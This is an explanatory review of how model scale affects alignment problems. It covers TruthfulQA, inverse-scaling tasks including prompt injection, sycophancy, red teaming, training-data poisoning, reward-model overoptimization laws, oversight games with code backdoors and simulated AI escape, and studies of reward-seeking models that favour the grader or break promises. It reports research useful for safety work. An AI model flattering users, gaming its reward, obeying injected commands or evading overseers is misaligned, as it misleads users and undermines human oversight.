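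Some faults seemed likely to get worse as models grew, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including falsehoods, insults and faulty programs. A better predictor should reproduce these more accurately. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" for cases where performance on a task declines as models grow.

### Popular falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether larger models are more truthful, using 817 questions on subjects about which some people hold false beliefs. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

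The team drafted questions, discarded those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. Because this made "no comment" truthful, the team also judged whether each answer was informative. For comparison, one person with internet access answered 250 of the questions. The last column of the table is the third column of figures divided by the second.

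| Who answered | Truthful | Informative | Both | Truthful share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37% | 73% | 14% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 32% | 86% | 19% | 22% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 24% | 96% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20% | 98% | 18% | 19% |
| The same, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58% | 63% | 21% | 34% |
| Person | 94% | 93% | 87% | 94% |

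Truthfulness fell by almost half from the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, mainly because the smallest model more often gave answers with no content, which counted as truthful. About one in five informative answers was true at every model size. The larger models still misled people more often, as the share of all answers that were informative but false rose from 59 percent to 79 percent.

Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, and none did significantly better than guessing. This is better evidence that larger models favoured the misconceptions, because a model has to choose one of the answers. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in some of the questions to turn them into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the original questions probably did not cause their lower scores.

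The team's choice of questions may have exaggerated the decline at the largest size, because they discarded only questions that the largest GPT-3 model got right. On questions they had not tested on that model, GPT-3's average truth score fell from 0.38 at 350 million parameters to 0.26 at 6.7 billion, then rose slightly to 0.28 at 175 billion. But truthfulness also declined overall in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models that the team had not used to choose questions.

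The prompt affected truthfulness more than model size did. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest model's score from 20 to 58 percent, although most of the gain came from uninformative answers.

The trend was less clear in newer models. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues reported that DeepMind's Gopher, OpenAI's InstructGPT and a model from Anthropic all improved again at their largest sizes on the multiple-choice test, though slowly. Extending InstructGPT's trend in a straight line would give a score of only 48 percent at 10²⁰ parameters, compared with 95 percent for a person. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice and warned against drawing strong conclusions from three data points per model.

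### Prompts and the alignment tax

The Anthropic model came from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wanted a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and studied seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. Their simplest method was a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. None showed the assistant refusing a harmful request.

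According to an automated detector, larger models wrote more toxic text without this prompt, but toxicity appeared to fall with size when the same models received the prompt before the request. Askell and colleagues found this reversal unsurprising because larger models are better at learning from their context.

The prompt also improved results on about 200 comparisons in which a model chose the better of two responses. These comparisons tested ability as well as good behaviour, so larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. The models scored highest on honesty, which the team found ironic because the same models made things up in conversation.

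The team also asked people to compare the models' responses. Ratings rose steadily from 197 million to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two largest models were equally capable and suspected that the raters, who had little training and an incentive to finish quickly, could not tell them apart.

Safety methods can make a model less capable, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python programs but made the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better. It slightly reduced performance on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by an amount that did not depend much on model size.

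Askell and colleagues then compared two ways of teaching a model good behaviour. In imitation learning, the model trains on good examples. In preference modelling, it learns to give the better of two responses a higher score. Preference modelling did much better when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, and its advantage grew somewhat with model size. It offered little benefit when answers were simply right or wrong, as with programs that either pass their tests or fail. These results were encouraging for RLHF, which depends on a preference model.

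The next year, Anthropic applied RLHF to models of the same sizes. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF made small models worse on a wide variety of tests. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no examples, and did about as well as they had without RLHF when it contained some. The pattern was similar for programming, though adding a couple of examples to the prompt helped slightly more than RLHF did. On TruthfulQA, the benefit of RLHF grew with model size.

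Bai and colleagues wrote in a footnote that alignment research on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models."

Size may not be the whole explanation, however. Bai and colleagues collected almost all the human feedback on responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so the smaller models trained against a preference model that had been trained on few responses like their own. The team raised this possibility but did not collect separate feedback for each model size, which would have tested it.

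Larger preference models were also less affected by the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. When the team gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in the smallest preference model and 1.5 percent in the largest.

### Attacks by people

In red teaming, people try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. Unlike a fixed list of test questions, red teamers can adapt to a model's defences. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 red-team attempts on Anthropic models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters.

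| Type of model | How it worked | Difficulty of provoking harm as size grew |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Saw one example conversation | Flat |
| Prompted | Learned from 14 conversations with a well-behaved assistant | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 responses, from which a preference model chose the two least harmful | Flat, but highest at every size |
| RLHF | Trained to write responses that the preference model scored highly | Increased |

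The prompted models were not significantly harder to provoke than the plain ones. This conflicts with the encouraging toxicity results of 2021, probably because the tests differed. In 2021 the team used a fixed set of text openings, whereas the crowdworkers could choose their own approach and talk to the model for several turns.

Rejection sampling gave the best protection, but often by producing evasive answers. A model can therefore get a high harmlessness score either by handling dangerous requests well or by evading them without saying anything useful.

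The rising trend for RLHF is encouraging but calls for some caution. Ganguli and colleagues measured harmlessness with a preference model, and they had trained the RLHF models to score well on the same kind of model. They also made the preference model as large as the assistant in each case, so the improvement could have come from a larger assistant, a larger preference model or both. About 50 of the crowdworkers made roughly 80 percent of the attacks, so the results depend heavily on the habits of a small group.

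### A contest to find tasks that get worse

In 2022 researchers offered up to $250,000 in prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that they received 99 entries over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, in part because many of the tasks did not sufficiently demonstrate real-world consequences.

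Entrants had to show results for GPT-3. The organizers then tested the entries on other models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, to check whether a decline also appeared outside OpenAI's models. They also hired people to confirm the intended answers, because incorrect labels can create the appearance of inverse scaling.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for the declines:

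- Larger models may rely too much on what they have memorized. When a prompt asked for a quotation beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" and ending in "heavy", they tended to prefer "fonder".
- They may imitate common human errors, such as rejecting a valid logical deduction.
- They may solve an easier problem that resembles the real one. A model that overlooks the word "not" in "A beagle is not a type of" will choose "dog".
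- They may learn the wrong lesson from correct examples. In one task, every example of a good bet had also paid off, so larger models judged the next bet by its result instead of its odds.

If performance declines because models solve an easier, similar problem, it may recover when larger models solve the intended one. Suppose a small model guesses on two-option questions and gets 50 percent right. A medium-sized model that answers 90 percent of ordinary questions correctly but ignores "not" will get only 10 percent of the negated ones right. A still larger model may notice the word and score well.

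In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for such reversals in Google's PaLM. The largest PaLM model had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. The table combines these results with McKenzie and colleagues' results for GPT-4.

| Task | What the model had to do | PaLM's performance as size grew | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Fell, then rose | – |
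| Memo Trap | Give a famous phrase an unusual ending | Fell, then rose | Below chance |
| NeQA | Notice "not" in a question | Fell, then rose | – |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Fell, then rose | – |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid deduction | Fell, then rose | Nearly perfect |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its result | Fell, then rose | Perfect |
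| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after several with the same answer | Rose | Nearly perfect |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds information | Fell | Good |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a pattern on request | Fell | Mixed |
| Redefine | Use a new definition, such as π = 462 | Fell | – |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a command without obeying it | Fell | – |

PaLM's performance still declined steadily as model size increased on only four tasks. When Jason Wei and colleagues added a single worked example to the prompt, performance on those four became flat or recovered at the largest size. Asking the model to reason step by step helped further on most tasks.

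McKenzie and colleagues noted that on three of the six tasks where PaLM's performance fell and then rose with model size, the larger models still did worse than small ones. Jason Wei's group acknowledged this too, and on some tasks even the best PaLM model performed near chance.

For security, prompt injection is the most worrying of the 11 tasks. An attacker hides a command in text that a model is supposed to process, for example to extract private information. Models got better at the contest's version, a copying task, until training compute reached about 10²¹ operations, then got worse. Small models could not copy the text, medium-sized ones could, and large ones increasingly followed the hidden command instead. At large sizes, the worst performers were models trained further with human feedback, perhaps because they were better at following instructions. McKenzie and colleagues expected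 this weakness to persist unless developers trained models to distinguish instructions from other text.

### How much a few sizes can show

Comparing model sizes within one family is much easier to interpret than comparing GPT-3 with PaLM, because the developer usually keeps the design, data and training method similar. But these families contain few models. If size had no effect and scores varied at random, the scores of three models would still rise or fall with size at every step one time in three. The chance would be one in 12 for four models and one in 2,520 for seven.

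Results from seven model sizes are therefore good evidence of a trend within the range tested, but they cannot rule out a reversal at a larger size. Performance on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then rose to 100 percent in GPT-4. Trends could also reverse during training, as when the performance of the largest Anthropic model in the contest on Resisting Correction changed direction more than once in a single run.

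The choice of test can magnify a trend, just as all-or-nothing scoring can make an ability appear emergent. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question was "Yes", so a model that became slightly more inclined to answer "No" could drop from 100 percent to nearly zero, and many did. The organizers scored Prompt Injection by loss, so a model could do worse just by becoming more confident in the same wrong answer.

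People entered the contest because they had looked for declines and found them, so the 11 winners out of 99 entries don't measure how often larger models get worse in general. They do show that greater scale can make a model less reliable on tasks that people find easy.

### Agreeing with the user

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write tests of other models' behaviour, which made it practical to examine many more properties. Some tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarizes their finding that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Perez's group also found that RLHF introduced biases that grew with model size, such as a preference for liberal answers to political questions.

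Jerry Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google (2023) got a similar result for sycophancy in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, which tested PaLM models of different sizes on three of the Perez tasks. Sycophancy increased with model size and with training to follow instructions. Because the tasks asked for opinions on matters such as politics, which have no correct answer, the team also tested the models on false sums. Models that could tell a sum was wrong still agreed with it if the user did. Sycophancy fell when the team trained the models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion was irrelevant to the answer.

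OpenAI's models did not follow this pattern. *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* reports results from one of the Perez tests on models that had only been pretrained. The original davinci agreed with the user 56.7 percent of the time and davinci-002 52.6 percent, little more than the 50 percent expected by chance. The results changed only slightly between two ways of ending the prompt. Size alone therefore did not produce sycophancy, and something in the data or training of the Anthropic and Google models probably contributed.

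Human feedback seemed a likely cause of sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In the data used to train such assistants, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

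Later tests of each training stage suggest that this is only part of the explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) attributes sycophancy mainly to pretraining and to the stage in which models imitate example responses, before they learn from preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) separates two behaviours in 13 versions of open models. Every model that had only been pretrained gave some weight to a claim in the prompt. Abandoning a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every model with further training. This distinction helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed, since a test of one behaviour may reveal little about the other.

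The relation with size also looks different in recent models. In *SyPS* (2026), the largest model tested, with 70 billion parameters, was on average the least sensitive to social cues that encourage sycophancy. But models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely, so size was a poor predictor of sensitivity. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reported a very strong negative correlation (−0.96) between size and sycophancy among small models that process both images and text. But this correlation seems to come from only about six models, and the task, scoring fantasy characters, is far removed from political opinions or false sums.

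These results do not show that the 2022 trend has reversed, because the researchers used different tests and models. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and pointed out that researchers had not checked whether people perceived the responses as sycophantic.

A change in training can outweigh any effect of model size. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become absurdly flattering. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI said it had trained the model too much on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other reward signals that had kept the behaviour in check. OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had rated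 it favourably. It restored an earlier version within days.

### Longer reasoning and poisoned data

By 2025 developers were also scaling the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. Step-by-step reasoning had reversed several of the declines in PaLM, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. The researchers built the tasks to find such failures, so the results do not contradict the large average gains from reasoning in mathematics and programming. However, a safety test with a short reasoning limit may miss faults that appear when the same model reasons for longer.

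Larger models may also gain less protection than expected from their larger training sets. In a poisoning attack, somebody plants documents in the training data to teach a model a hidden behaviour. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and other institutions found that the number of documents needed was nearly constant across the model sizes they tested. Large models would be much harder to poison if the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model ten times larger trains on ten times as much text, so the attacker needs to control only about a tenth of the percentage needed for the smaller model.

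## Scaling laws for reward-model overoptimization

Researchers found a formula for one alignment failure in this period, reward-model overoptimization, but plots of truthfulness, sycophancy and harmlessness against model size did not yield one comparable to the formulas for loss. When a developer trains a language model against a reward model, as in RLHF, the responses improve for a while. If training goes on long enough, they get worse even though the reward model's score keeps rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

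### Summaries that readers liked less

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) described reward-model overoptimization in an early use of RLHF at OpenAI, on summaries of Reddit posts. The method worked very well overall. Readers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate examples.

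The team then trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, each optimized more strongly than the last, and asked people to judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with more training, human ratings fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, people tended to prefer the summaries with lower reward-model scores.

A reward model learns from limited data, so it has biases that training can exploit, such as a bias toward longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6 percent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4 percent of the time.

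### A large model in place of the judges

Measuring such a curve carefully is expensive because every point requires new human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. This let them optimize a language model against a proxy and compute the gold score at any point.

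"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested two kinds of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score from the proxy reward model. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself (the "policy") to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The team measured the amount of optimization by how far the responses had moved from the original ones, using a quantity called the KL divergence:

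KL = average of ln(probability after optimization / probability before)

The KL divergence is an average over responses from the optimized policy. If each of those responses is ten times as likely as it was before optimization, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If optimization has not changed the policy, the divergence is zero. The scaling laws use d, the square root of the KL divergence.

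For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence follows from n alone:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Keeping the best of n responses gives a KL divergence from the original policy of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The ln n term arises because the very best responses become n times as likely. The subtracted term accounts for the times when the best of the n is not that good. The best of 1,000 responses is 5.9 nats from the original policy, and the best of 60,000 is only 10.

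Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, an answer about a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Scores on a single question change abruptly like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

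### Where the curves peak

The curves for the gold score R are:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The original policy has an average gold score of zero. The constants α and β come from fitting the data. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold score rises, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it.

At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

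d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β

(One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd

The table shows a best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

| Responses sampled (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
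| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The first ten responses bring most of the gain. The curve is nearly flat from 100 responses to a few thousand, then falls slowly. A developer who sampled 60,000 responses would do slightly worse than one who sampled 100, at 600 times the cost. Losing the entire gain would take about 200 billion responses, so overoptimization by sampling mostly wastes money.

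Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20 nats, falls to 0.79 at 100 nats and returns to zero at about 150. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a long run can continue past the peak.

The evidence for the best-of-n law is stronger than the evidence for the reinforcement learning law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had sampled at most 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They also tested whether the early part of each reinforcement learning curve predicted the rest, but that was not a true advance prediction. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong near the start. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated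 worse or needed an extra constant.

### Proxies, comparisons and policies

Larger proxies were more robust. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the team could hold α fixed and attribute all of the improvement to a lower β. Because β appears in an exponent, small changes have large effects. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the best gold score by a quarter.

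More comparisons also helped, but the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while training on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never identified an explicit law for the amount of preference data. This is a significant gap for developers deciding whether to pay for more labels or a bigger reward model.

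Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising because a more capable model might be expected to exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner. But the team tested only two sizes, which is weak evidence that larger policies are no more dangerous to optimize.

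Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point, as Stiennon and colleagues had done. In Gao's experiments, this KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, perhaps the most awkward result for common practice. The penalty acted much like stopping the run early. The team cautioned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

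KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so the gold score may still be rising for one method at a KL divergence well past the other's peak. When the team plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

### Why the score falls

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the expected gain in the true score is

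true gain = proxy gain × Var(true score) / [Var(true score) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. That is disappointing, but the true score never goes down.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit, and optimization will eventually produce answers that are much too long. On this interpretation, α partly reflects noise and β mostly reflects how badly the proxy scores unfamiliar responses.

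Collecting new labels as the policy changes should therefore help, since it makes the unfamiliar responses familiar. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the law for reinforcement learning implies an extra gold score of

β × d × ln k

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single run to d = 10 ends at a score of 0.79, while four stages of 2.5 end at 6.3. I would not take the 6.3 literally, because it assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. Under those assumptions, the predicted score grows without limit as stages are added. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of stages. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization but that each round helps less.

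### The gold model is only a model

The main limit of these experiments is that people did not judge whether the responses with high gold scores were good. The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3-style networks, so they may share blind spots. A policy that exploited a shared flaw would raise both scores and appear to be improving. In the riddle example, the response selected from 30,000 was a definition of a pothole. It had a slightly higher gold score than "A sponge", though few people would consider it the better answer.

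Human labels are also less consistent than the gold model's. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other on only 73 percent of comparisons. People may also choose a response that merely looks right. Gao and colleagues called this mismatch between labels and what people want the most important thing their experiments left out. The human ratings of summaries support the general shape of the curve, a rise followed by a fall, but provide little evidence about the constants.

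### Sudden drops

Nine months earlier, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had reported less reassuring results with smaller reinforcement learning agents. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They varied the size of the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger agents did worse on the true objective with five of the nine rewards, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt.

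In one traffic task, the true objective was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for the average speed of the cars. Small networks slowed the highway traffic slightly to let a car merge. Networks above a certain size kept the merging car stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered the stopped car, no longer had to slow down. But the average commute got longer because some people never arrived.

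The count of five depends partly on what the researchers chose as the true objective. The insulin example is much easier to dispute than the traffic one. Larger networks were better at preventing dangerously low blood sugar, which the reward measured, but Pan and colleagues classed this as misaligned because the treatment cost more and a poorer patient might prefer the cheapest plan.

The proxy and the true objective were positively correlated in most of the tasks, so checking that they usually agree would not have been enough. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but each detector they report did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. They supported forecasting from scaling laws but warned that "trend extrapolation alone is not enough to ensure the safety of ML systems."

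It is not obvious how to reconcile this with Gao's smooth curves. Gao and colleagues mostly varied the reward model, while Pan and colleagues varied the agent. Averaging probably matters too, because many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve. Gao's averages covered a broad range of prompts, whereas each of Pan's tasks had one or two exploits that an agent either found or missed. If averaging does hide such jumps, a developer could predict the average damage from overoptimization fairly well and still be surprised by a particular bad behaviour.

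### Training without a reward model

Many developers later adopted methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. These methods can also overoptimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested three of them on the Reddit summaries in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. Some runs that were allowed to move far reached their best quality after only a quarter of the training data.

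Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, and that is essentially Gao's formula for best-of-n. The data therefore confirm that quality rises and then falls, but don't show which formula describes the curve. The quality scores came from GPT-4, so a model was again used in place of human judges.

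Unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the size of the language model made a large difference. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest held up much better. The two results may not conflict, because direct methods use a single network as both policy and reward model. Enlarging it therefore also enlarges the reward model, which Gao and colleagues had found to help. Smaller models also relied more on simple cues such as length, although correcting for length did not prevent the deterioration.

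Increasing model size has not eliminated the problem in newer systems either. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest model tested (32 billion parameters) still exploited the better of two reward designs 11.9 percent of the time.

### Laws for oversight

A reward model is one way for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked for laws that cover supervision more generally. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to catch or contain an opponent, and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. They plotted these ratings against the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. They modelled skill at each game as flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rising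 in a straight line, then flat again once further ability stops helping.

The slopes differed a great deal. In debates, where the judge is the guard, greater capability improved the judge's performance but not the debater's. In a game about hiding malicious code in a program, capability helped the attacker more than the guard, but mainly because stronger models wrote backdoors that worked, not ones that were harder to spot.

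Engels and colleagues also analysed a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. The chain works only if every step succeeds. Suppose a guard beats an equally capable opponent ten times out of eleven, a 400-point Elo advantage, and has to oversee a system 400 points stronger. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, direct oversight works half the time. Adding one intermediate model raises the chance of success to 76 percent at each step and 58 percent overall. With three intermediate models, the overall chance falls to 52 percent because more steps have to succeed.

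| Game | Success of chained oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

These rates are alarmingly low for a method that some developers hope to rely on, and they fall further as the gap widens. However, the games only crudely approximate real oversight. In the escape game, another language model determines what happens, and role-playing an AI's escape is very different from carrying one out.

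### Models that aim at the grader

Gao and colleagues excluded the possibility that a policy might actively manipulate the proxy, because their models were too weak to do so. They warned that their laws could break down once models gained this ability. By 2026 researchers were studying a related tendency called reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. Such a model could exploit a grader's mistakes even if it had never come across them in training.

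Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader is right, a model that optimizes for the grader's approval behaves identically to one that optimizes for doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished them by training two copies of a model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that users or developers want the opposite, while the other learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies used that style measures how far the model favors the grader's preference over that of users or developers.

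They applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. In one test of honesty, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

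The method also passed a check on an open model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards. The measured gap rose from 33 to 86 points after that training. But the main result comes from one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat it on the open model Olmo 3, which found no such effect. That was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training may have differed too much from o3's for the failure to be strong evidence against the original result.

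No one has yet fitted a scaling law for reward-seeking, though there are proposals for what one might look like. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because reasoning about the grader can be reinforced on every task, while a habit that suits one task is reinforced only on that task. In the toy model, the less inclined a model is to reason about the grader at the start, the more variety it takes for this reasoning to become dominant. The boundary between where it does and doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Companies still have good reasons to vary their training tasks, since variety also helps a model handle unfamiliar work. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for calculating which training pressures make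 a trait more common.

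## How compute came to guide safety research and policy

By the time Gao and colleagues were fitting curves to reward models, many alignment researchers took it for granted that they should experiment on large language models, though this was a recent habit. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers, a foundation, a new company and several governments all made decisions that treated scale as the thing to study or control. Some cited scaling laws as a reason. Others gave different reasons in their documents, though scaling laws plausibly influenced them too.

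### Planning for known methods

The argument for aligning systems built with existing methods is older than the scaling laws. In November 2016 Paul Christiano urged researchers to plan for "prosaic" AGI, which could replicate human behaviour without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of such AGI at more than 10 percent, because learning algorithms given plenty of computation and data had repeatedly done better than people expected.

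Christiano did not think such work was premature, because researchers could guess unknown details such as the network's design. If the most likely design had a one-in-four chance of being right, knowing the correct design in advance would make their work at most four times as productive. He also guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years, and AI that arrived that soon was more likely to come from known methods.

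Some researchers disagreed, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the theoretical group that Yudkowsky co-founded. They thought aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that people first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. He added that strong evidence that this problem had none would also be valuable, because people would then know they had to rely on coordination to prevent a disaster.

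Christiano wrote this more than three years before Kaplan and colleagues published their curves, so scaling laws cannot have been his reason. He could later test the idea on large language models. According to Filan (2021), he later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, and he led Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries.

### Practising on GPT-3

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (March 2021), Cotra proposed that many more people work on aligning such models. GPT-3's training data included a vast amount of text about illness, so it could probably give better health advice than a typical stranger on the internet, but it tended to imitate the stranger instead. Cotra wanted researchers to find out how people could get the best possible advice from a model that knew more than they did, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

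Her main suggestion was a method called sandwiching. Researchers might first train a model to translate between English and French using feedback from people fluent in both. They would then try to match that quality using feedback only from people who barely knew one of the languages. These people could divide the task into small pieces or get help from other models. Researchers would compare the result with the fluent speakers' version to see whether the second stage had worked. If AI eventually surpasses everyone, all its supervisors will, like the less fluent speakers, lack the expertise to judge its work unaided.

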